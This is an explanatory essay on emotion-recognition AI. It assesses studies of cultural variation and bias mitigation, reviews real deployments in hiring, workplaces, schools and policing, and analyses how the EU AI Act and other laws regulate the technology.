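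In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues extended this argument to recent research. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), they analysed machine-learning studies by both basic emotion theorists and constructionists. They concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers put into them, and so hadn't settled the dispute. They also reported that people in Western studies scowl in only about 35% of angry episodes. Barrett is a leading constructionist, but the criticism applies to constructionist models too.

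A study of brain scans reported links between patterns of brain activity and average ratings of 34 emotion categories. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed its data with as few assumptions as possible about how they would vary. The reanalysis didn't find the original links, and it found large differences between individuals. Barrett also took part in this work, and the team had predicted the result from its own theory. The reanalysis shows that the finding depends on the method and its starting assumptions, but it doesn't show that the second method is right.

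Supporters of large data-driven studies reasonably reply that such studies don't have to assume a short list of categories. In the imitation study by Brooks and colleagues, the words for anger in the six countries could have gone with six different movements, but they didn't. Training a classifier on labels and scoring it against more of the same labels doesn't test the categories in a comparable way.

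This reply is only partly successful. The analysis could combine or separate the study's 48 concepts, but it couldn't reveal an emotion that none of them described, or an expression missing from the photographs. It also used average ratings, which hide differences between individuals. A data-driven study can therefore show that groups share some categories, but not that those categories are the best ones for a given group.

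Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the same varied data under different theories. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, made a start on this by comparing classifiers trained on emotion labels with methods that sort the data without them. In *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* (2025), 12 research groups worked on the same recordings of 30 people, with different training and testing procedures. A company could add a more practical check by predicting an outcome instead of a label, such as whether a caller later complains. A complaint wouldn't prove the caller was angry, but it wouldn't depend on the annotators' judgments.

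### Balancing the training data

The most obvious remedy is to add people from neglected groups to the training data, and Fan and colleagues tested this. They trained a network many times, varying the number of pictures from one racial group while holding the number from most others constant. Across the runs, that group had no pictures, as many as each of the others, or up to twice as many.

The study used two very different collections. CAFE contains posed photographs of children whose race the participants reported. AffectNet contains varied photographs from the internet, and software had to estimate each person's race. The table shows the results as the chosen group's share approached balance. F1 combines precision and recall. The demographic parity ratio divides the lowest rate at which the model predicts an emotion in any racial group by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

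| | CAFE | AffectNet, small sample | AffectNet, large sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from each other group | 40–50 | 50 | 3,500 |
| F1 for the chosen group | Rose by 27.2 points on average | About 15%, no clear trend | About 55%, no clear trend |
| Demographic parity ratio | Rose by 15.7 points on average | No clear trend | Flat or falling |
| Equalised odds ratio | Rose clearly only for Latino children | No clear trend | Flat or falling |

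Balancing the training data helped with the small set of posed faces, up to a point. Part of the gain may have come from more data, because the researchers added pictures of one group without removing any of the others. Going from no children in the chosen group to five also enlarged the whole training set by about a quarter. The equalised odds ratio, which compares groups' rates of correct and false detections, mostly did not improve, so better recognition of the chosen group didn't reliably make errors more equal.

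The large AffectNet sample resembles ordinary development more closely, and balancing it by race produced no visible improvement. The network may already have learned as much as it could from the faces of other groups. Fan and colleagues suggest that biased labels may also have limited how much it could learn from more pictures. A third possible explanation is that the software used to estimate race made mistakes, leaving the set unbalanced. The software seemed fairly reliable for white, Black, Latino and East Asian faces but less so for others.

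Image blur may change how much a mixed training set helps. In *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents*, Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of ten small classifiers that learned from clear pictures of one another's faces, then classified the expressions in increasingly blurred ones. The faces came from a Japanese and a Western collection. An even mix reduced the early loss of accuracy, but in uneven mixes, heavy blur amplified the weaknesses of whichever group was in the majority. The Japanese collection contains only ten women, and the two collections differ in lighting and resolution, so the results are a reason to test systems on poor images but do not show how real systems behave.

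Balanced data is still useful because developers need enough people from each group to measure the errors and to learn what that group's expressions mean. But it can't supply the missing distinction between groups A, B and C, and if the labels are biased, adding more pictures also adds more biased labels.

### Telling the system about culture

If the same movement means different things in different groups, a system could take the group into account. In *Beyond Universality*, Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) built a video collection and a model to do this. The collection, GCC-FER, has 23,934 five-second clips of people the researchers classed as African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. Annotators labelled each clip with one of seven expressions, and the researchers dropped clips on which the annotators disagreed.

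The model, CA-FER, works in four steps:

1. Software scores 20 action units in 16 frames of each clip and averages the scores over all the clips from a group. This gives a profile of how strongly the group's faces tend to move.
2. The model converts each profile into 128 numbers, which it goes on adjusting during training.
3. From those numbers it calculates two further lists for group *k*, a set of multipliers *a*ₖ and a set of shifts *b*ₖ.
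4. A video network summarises each new clip as a list of 768 numbers, *f*. The model adjusts the summary for the person's group before choosing an expression:

*f*′ = *a*ₖ ⊙ *f* + *b*ₖ,

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The same face can therefore lead to different answers depending on the group.

The researchers compared CA-FER with simpler ways of supplying group information. The score averages recall across the seven expressions, so rare expressions count as much as common ones.

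| Information about the group | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Adjustable numbers with a random starting point | 57.0% |
| The group's name alone | 59.0% |
| A separate final stage for each group | 59.4% |
| The facial profile, without further adjustment | 59.5% |
| The facial profile, adjusted in training (CA-FER) | 61.7% |

CA-FER scored 7.5 points higher than a model given no group information. Naming the group accounted for 4.8 of those points, so the facial profiles added only 2.7.

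Some of the gain may also have nothing to do with how people express emotion. In GCC-FER, 35% of the South Asian clips are neutral, compared with 14% of the East Asian ones. A model given the group label can use these proportions to improve its predictions without learning anything about South Asian or East Asian faces. The test clips had the same proportions as the training clips, but the expressions of passengers at an airport wouldn't. The group label also indicates where a video came from, because the African and South Asian clips came from YouTube and the others from an existing collection called DFEW.

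The results on DFEW alone raise further doubts. Average recall rose from 53.1% with no adjustment to 58.9% when every clip received the same adjustment, based on a global profile, and to 63.9% with a profile for each group. A uniform adjustment contains no information about a person's culture, and the next layer of the network could in principle have learned the same adjustment. More than half of the gain therefore probably comes from how the training went. The paper's recall figures for each expression on DFEW, apparently from one of five rounds of testing, also average only about 53%. Overall accuracy improved much less than average recall, from 62.7% to 65.2%.

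It is also unclear whether CA-FER narrows the gaps between groups, because Singh and colleagues give no results for each group with and without the adjustment. They trained a separate model for each group, and average recall ranged from 58.3% for South Asians to 63.1% for Caucasians. The South Asian group had more clips than the Caucasian one, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its lower score. Testing CA-FER with and without the adjustment on each group, using an equal mix of expressions from the same kind of video, would show whether adjusting for culture helps.

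### Which culture does a person belong to?

A culture-aware system also has to select which adjustment to apply. For GCC-FER, two annotators judged each person's group from the video, and DeepFace classified the face as a third check. Singh and colleagues kept a clip if two of the three labels matched. The annotators agreed 89% of the time, but this shows only that they had similar ideas of what each group looks like.

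Appearance is a poor guide to the culture a person grew up in. Chinese girls adopted by American families made more disgusted faces than girls in China did, but an annotator would probably put both in the same group. The label "African" covers both Hadza hunter-gatherers and office workers in Lagos, who have learned different languages and display rules. Singh and colleagues plan to use finer cultural divisions, which should help but will leave fewer examples in each.

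The invented groups illustrate what happens when people are assigned to the wrong group. Suppose that a quarter of the people who look like members of group A grew up in group C. Among 1,000 people with this appearance, 230 will scowl, and 120 of those (52%) will be angry. A system that relies on appearance will learn this figure and apply it to all of them, although it is too low for those who grew up in A and too high for those who grew up in C.

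The airline could ask customers for their cultural background instead. Many would have more than one answer, and some would object to the question. A passport or a choice of language is easier to obtain, but someone raised in Seoul and someone raised in Toronto can both hold a Korean passport. Even with a correct answer, the airline would know little about the individual, since differences between individuals in the video study by Cowen and colleagues were much larger than differences between countries. Giving a language model a nationality has the same weakness, and the models were sometimes wrong about that nationality's habits as well.

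### Comparing people with themselves

A system could avoid the question of culture by learning how each person usually looks or sounds. It would then measure how far a new expression departs from that baseline,

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *x* is the new score, *m* the person's average and *s* the usual spread of that person's scores. Take two customers whose brows are both lowered to a strength of 2.0 on OpenFace's scale. One averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.5, so *z* is 3 and the expression is unusual. The other averages 1.8 with a spread of 0.6, so *z* is only about 0.3 and the lowered brow is probably just a habit.

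The closest evidence for this approach comes from the video study by Cowen and colleagues, where making the same adjustment for whole countries allowed a model trained on Americans to work on Japanese viewers. When Ruch compared individual Germans with themselves, the link between facial expression and feeling was also much closer than it usually is in comparisons between people.

Baselines would help most with people like those in group C, who scowl frequently but often for reasons other than anger. They would do little for members of group B who show no change when angry. The baseline also has to come from ordinary moments. If the airline has recorded a customer only during complaints, the system will treat her angry voice as normal and fail to detect her anger the next time. No earlier recording exists for most strangers at a desk, and collecting one means keeping a file on how each customer's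 face or voice behaves.

### Adding the situation

Context can help when neither the group nor the baseline does. The traveller's cancelled flight, for example, is a better clue to her anger than her smile is. Barrett and colleagues argue that systems would be more reliable if they took account of a person's voice, words and circumstances as well as the face. Annotators' ratings were closer to speakers' own when the annotators heard utterances in context, which supports this argument for human judges.

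But a system that has data about the cancellation may stop using cues from the traveller. If 60% of people whose flights are cancelled are angry, software that labels all of them angry will be right 60% of the time without analysing any faces. It will look more accurate than software that detects scowls, but it will be wrong about every calm passenger.

Situations don't have the same meaning everywhere either. GPT-4, for example, predicted that people would feel guilty about not tipping a waiter, which was wrong for Germany and the Emirates. Adding context can therefore replace a mistaken rule about faces with a mistaken rule about events. Developers would have to test a system on the context without the face or voice to find out how much of its answer comes from the person. At the airline desk, the clerk can also ask the traveller how she is and what she needs. Her answer may change once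 she knows that somebody is trying to find her a seat.

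## Who is harmed by misreadings, and what does the law allow?

A misread emotion does harm when somebody acts on the misreading. If the airline's software misses the traveller's anger, she may wait longer for help. A job applicant, a pupil or a suspect has more to lose and usually doesn't see the score. Employers, schools and police forces have tried emotion-recognition systems, but there is little proof that a wrong label made a particular person lose out on a job or a grade. This lack of proof isn't very reassuring, because people can't complain about a label they don't know they received.

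### Job interviews

HireVue, an American company, records job interviews and scores them with software, and for several years it based the scores partly on applicants' faces. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the practice was unfair and deceptive. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped, saying that facial analysis added little to what it could predict from applicants' words. If so, employers had been judging applicants partly on evidence of little value, though it isn't known whether anyone was turned down for a job because of it.

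An applicant to the pharmacy chain CVS sued in Massachusetts over a recorded HireVue interview. The applicant alleged that Affectiva's software had analysed their facial expressions in what amounted to a lie detector test, which state law forbids employers to use. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, but the parties then settled, so the court never ruled on whether the software had misjudged anyone.

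Applicants also change their behaviour to suit the software. Reuters reported in 2020 that a careers consultant in Seoul was telling people preparing for AI interviews to smile with their eyes instead of forcing a smile with their lips. Such coaching favours people who can pay for it and weakens any link between a smile and a feeling.

### Monitoring at work

Some employers require workers to show particular expressions. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that a Canon subsidiary in Beijing had installed cameras that let employees into rooms only if they smiled. In 2024 the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon began using a system called Mr Smile in about 240 shops to rate how staff greet customers, including their expressions and tone of voice. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Burger King has announced a headset chatbot that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank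 you".

These systems reward workers for displaying an emotion whether or not they feel it, so workers can satisfy the systems by surface acting. A worker who usually shows politeness with a calm, closed-mouth smile may have to act more than a colleague who grins easily. This harm is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

A system that flags bad moods can do more damage, because managers often act on totals, which can turn a small difference in error rates into a large difference in how often workers are disciplined. Suppose two clerks each take 200 calls a week and never lose their tempers. The software wrongly flags anger in 1% of the first clerk's calls and 2.5% of the second's, because the second clerk has an accent that was rare in the training data. A manager calls in anyone with four or more flags in a week. If the errors are independent, the first clerk will be called in about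 14% of weeks and the second about 74%.

Research on monitored workers gives some support to these fears. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small one with stress (0.11). The analysis covered all kinds of electronic monitoring, so it can't show what emotion recognition adds.

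*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 395 people in the United States about emotion recognition at work. About a third saw no benefit to themselves. Just over half worried about privacy, and about a third worried that employers would trust wrong inferences. Many respondents were imagining the technology rather than describing their experience of it, so the survey is better evidence of what workers expect than of what happens to them.

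### Call centres

Call-centre software can analyse the employee, the customer or both. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the insurer MetLife used a program called Cogito, which analysed calls and showed agents on-screen prompts, such as a heart when they seemed to need to show more empathy. MetLife said that customer satisfaction had risen by 13%. If that holds, it is a real benefit, but the figure is MetLife's own and doesn't show that the program recognised empathy equally well in every accent.

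For customers, the clearest case comes from Hungary, where Budapest Bank used software to look for emotion in recorded calls and rank callers by how dissatisfied they seemed, so that staff could decide whom to ring back. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000), partly because it hadn't properly told callers about the analysis. The authority established a breach of the callers' rights without needing to show that the software had ranked anyone wrongly, though a caller who stayed polite while furious could easily have ended up at the bottom of the list.

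### Classrooms

In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, installed cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds and sorted their expressions into seven categories, including anger, fear and surprise. One pupil told reporters that he no longer dared let his mind wander. His remark shows that he felt pressure to look attentive, but it doesn't show whether the cameras affected how much he learned.

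CNN reported in 2021 that 83 schools in Hong Kong were using 4 Little Trees, a program that analyzes children's expressions through a webcam while they work at home and gives the teacher a report on how they seem to be doing. This may help a teacher who can't see the class, but the software could misclassify a child frowning in concentration as angry or upset. Whether teachers treated children differently because of such mistakes is unknown.

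### Police stations and borders

The most serious allegation concerns Xinjiang, where a software engineer said he had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations. He told the BBC in 2021 that the authorities had tested them on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He said that the system looked for signs of anxiety and that police used it to prejudge people without credible evidence. The BBC didn't name him, and his account hasn't been tested in court. If his account is accurate, the system's readings were especially weak grounds for suspicion, since almost anyone would be anxious in a police station.

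The EU funded iBorderCtrl, a project in which an animated border guard questioned travellers while software searched their faces for signs of lying. A reporter for The Intercept tried it at the Hungarian border in 2019 and answered honestly, but the software judged four of 16 answers to be false. The error had no consequences for the reporter because this was a trial.

Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* reports that in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice refused access to documents about the project to protect commercial interests. A traveller whom such a system wrongly flagged would face the same obstacle to getting information.

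### The case for use

Supporters have better evidence for software that helps the person using it. Voss and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. In addition to their usual therapy, some of the children used smart glasses at home that named the expressions on other people's faces. Their scores on a standard measure of social skills rose by 4.58 points more than the other children's. The researchers found no reliable effect on their other main measures, and the ratings came from parents, who knew which children had the glasses. Still, this was a controlled test of a practical benefit, which workplace and classroom systems mostly lack.

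Blind people may also want to know whether the person in front of them is smiling. A wrong answer can embarrass the user, but the user can correct it by asking a question.

Systems that detect when a driver is falling asleep can prevent crashes. But fatigue isn't an emotion, so these systems add little to the safety case for software that is supposed to detect anger or dishonesty.

### Withdrawals, products and patents

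In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotions, a feature Rhue had tested on basketball players. New customers were refused access immediately, and existing customers had a year before they lost it. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups of people. It kept the technology available for Seeing AI, its app for blind users.

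Other vendors were still selling emotion recognition for workplaces more than a year after the EU had banned it, according to UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion piece in the trade press. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat. In the same article, Benjamin Granger of the survey company Qualtrics argues that listening to employees becomes monitoring when it is done in secret.

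Large companies are also filing patents. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among those interested in data on how people feel at work. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a Meta patent for a device that records what someone says and analyses tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Companies patent many things they never sell, so these filings show that they are interested in the technology but not that they use it.

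### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

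Lawmakers gave cultural variation as one reason for the ban. In *Recital 44*, part of the Act's preamble, they express serious concern about the science of emotion recognition because emotional expression varies "considerably across cultures and situations", and even within one person. They also warn of discriminatory outcomes and cite the imbalance of power at work and in education, which explains why the ban covers only those two settings.

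The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret the ban broadly in some respects. "Workplace" includes recruitment and probation, and "education" includes admissions tests. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. It may also use emotion recognition to train staff if the people who decide on promotion never see the results.

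The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. The medical exception covers therapy with certified medical devices, or help for people who are autistic, blind or deaf. Employers can't use it to screen staff for burnout or depression. An employer may measure anxiety in someone who handles dangerous machines or chemicals if the anxiety creates a specific danger, but may not use the data to judge that person's work.

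An important limit of the ban for misreadings is what counts as inferring an emotion. Under the guidelines, a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile isn't recognising emotion, but software that concludes from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy is. An employer could therefore require smiles and count them without breaking the ban, as long as the software draws no conclusion about mood. Employees would be protected from mistaken inferences but could still be pressured to smile.

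The second limit is that the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, meaning data drawn from a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, voice or gait. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention this limit, but the European Commission's guidelines take it from the Act's definition of an emotion-recognition system and apply it to the ban for consistency. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers stress from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not software that infers it from the words typed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban is narrower than the Act's definition. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

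Excluding text from the ban makes little sense if the aim is to prevent unfair errors. The models that misclassified African American English as angry all analyzed text. Under the Commission's interpretation, an employer could run a similar model on its staff's messages and make the same errors without breaking the ban.

### What the EU allows with conditions

Emotion recognition outside work and education is mostly legal, but Statewatch's *Annex I*, a copy of the Act's list, classes it as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Their data must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for any group.

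The European Commission's *Article 50* also requires organisations that use these systems to tell people clearly that they do, no later than the first exposure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers recordings that software analyses later. But the notice doesn't have to explain what the system is for, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A traveller might learn that the airline analyses her voice without learning that the result affects how soon someone answers.

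The table shows how these rules would apply to the airline.

| What the airline analyses | Banned? | Notice of emotion recognition? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's face or voice, for her mood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Words of the traveller's chat message | No | No | Not as emotion recognition |
| Rhythm of the traveller's typing, for her mood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk's face or voice, for the clerk's mood | Yes | | |
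| Number of times the clerk smiles | No | No | Yes, if used to evaluate the clerk |
| Words of the clerk's messages | No, on the Commission's reading | No | Yes, if used to evaluate the clerk |

The last two rows are high-risk because a separate entry on the list covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers.

Police and border authorities have more freedom than employers. The European Commission's *Biometrics* treats a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" as high-risk, not banned. The Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* does the same for software that gives border guards a credibility score during an interview. Both examples are hypothetical. The duty to inform people also doesn't apply where the law permits emotion recognition to detect, prevent or investigate crimes.

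This is hard to reconcile with the recital. A suspect or an asylum seeker has even less power than an employee, who can at least resign. If cultural variation makes the technology unfit to judge a cashier, it is no better suited to judging a frightened traveller who is speaking through an interpreter.

### Later dates and little enforcement

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses on that list. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education didn't change.

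According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk rules also won't cover a system already on the market by December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. A company could therefore start selling a poorly tested system now and keep selling the same model to other companies after December 2027.

Companies may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, which should help with testing. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, restrict access to the data, and delete it afterwards. Under these conditions, an airline could legally test whether its software misreads Chinese customers more often than others, but this provision doesn't require it to do so if the software is outside the high-risk category.

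Enforcement has been slow. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list the following March. In the most relevant public case, Italy's data protection authority issued a warning on 14 May 2026 to Myndoor, a start-up near Milan whose software analysed workplace chat to infer employees' stress (PPC Land, *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws*, 2026). The authority cited both the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, but imposed no fine. Because this case involved written messages, companies can't assume that analysing text is safe just because the Commission places it outside the emotion ban.

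### Britain, the United States and South Korea

Britain has no specific ban on emotion recognition. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations in October 2022 that emotion-analysis technology was immature and might never work. It said it had yet to see any that met data protection requirements, and that it was particularly concerned about the risk of discrimination. The warning created no new duty. Documents published in 2024 showed that Network Rail had tested Amazon software that could estimate passengers' emotions from station cameras.

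American rules differ by state and are strongest in hiring. Since 2020, Illinois employers who use AI to analyse video interviews have had to tell applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Applicants who refuse may lose the chance of a job, so the consent requirement gives less protection to people who badly need work. Employers who rely on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person must also report the race and ethnicity of the people they accept and reject. Since January 2026, another Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

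South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, doesn't ban emotion recognition. It treats AI as "high-impact" when it is used for hiring or to analyse biometric data in criminal investigations, and requires companies to manage the risks, provide human oversight and inform people. The applicants who paid to learn how to smile would have a right to know about the software, but they would still have an incentive to smile when it analyses them.

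### A ban, a test or a notice?

Telling people that an emotion-recognition system is in use is the cheapest remedy, but it doesn't correct any wrong labels. It helps most when people can leave or ask to deal with a human instead. Customers sometimes can, but employees and detainees usually can't. Notice can also make misreadings worse by prompting people to change their expressions for the camera.

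Testing is better suited to errors that differ between groups, but only if it measures the right thing. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits comparing groups' pass rates. Suppose all applicants are suitable, and the software wrongly rejects 5% of one group as hostile and 10% of the other. The pass rates are 95% and 90%, so the audit reports a ratio of about 0.95. American regulators traditionally start to worry below 0.8, so the tool looks fair even though people in the second group are twice as likely to be wrongly rejected.

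An accuracy test would reveal that gap, but annotators' labels can be wrong, so a regulator would have to require people's own reports of their emotions, collected in the setting where the system will run. Employers also may not comply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted the audits required in New York. Some of the others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, which an outsider couldn't check.

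A ban avoids these problems because nobody has to prove an individual error. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* supports a ban partly by arguing that these tools wrongly assume expressions are universal. This claim overstates the evidence, but the case for a ban doesn't depend on it, because a face is weak evidence of one person's feelings in any culture.

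A ban can block useful tools, so the exceptions for therapy and accessibility are sensible. A blind user who chooses an app can learn when to distrust it, so testing and clear information should be enough for such apps. A ban fits better where one person holds power over another, the system's label can be used against the weaker person, and nobody is likely to ask that person whether the label was right. Work and school meet that description. Police interviews and border checks do too, but the EU only sets conditions on the use of emotion recognition there.
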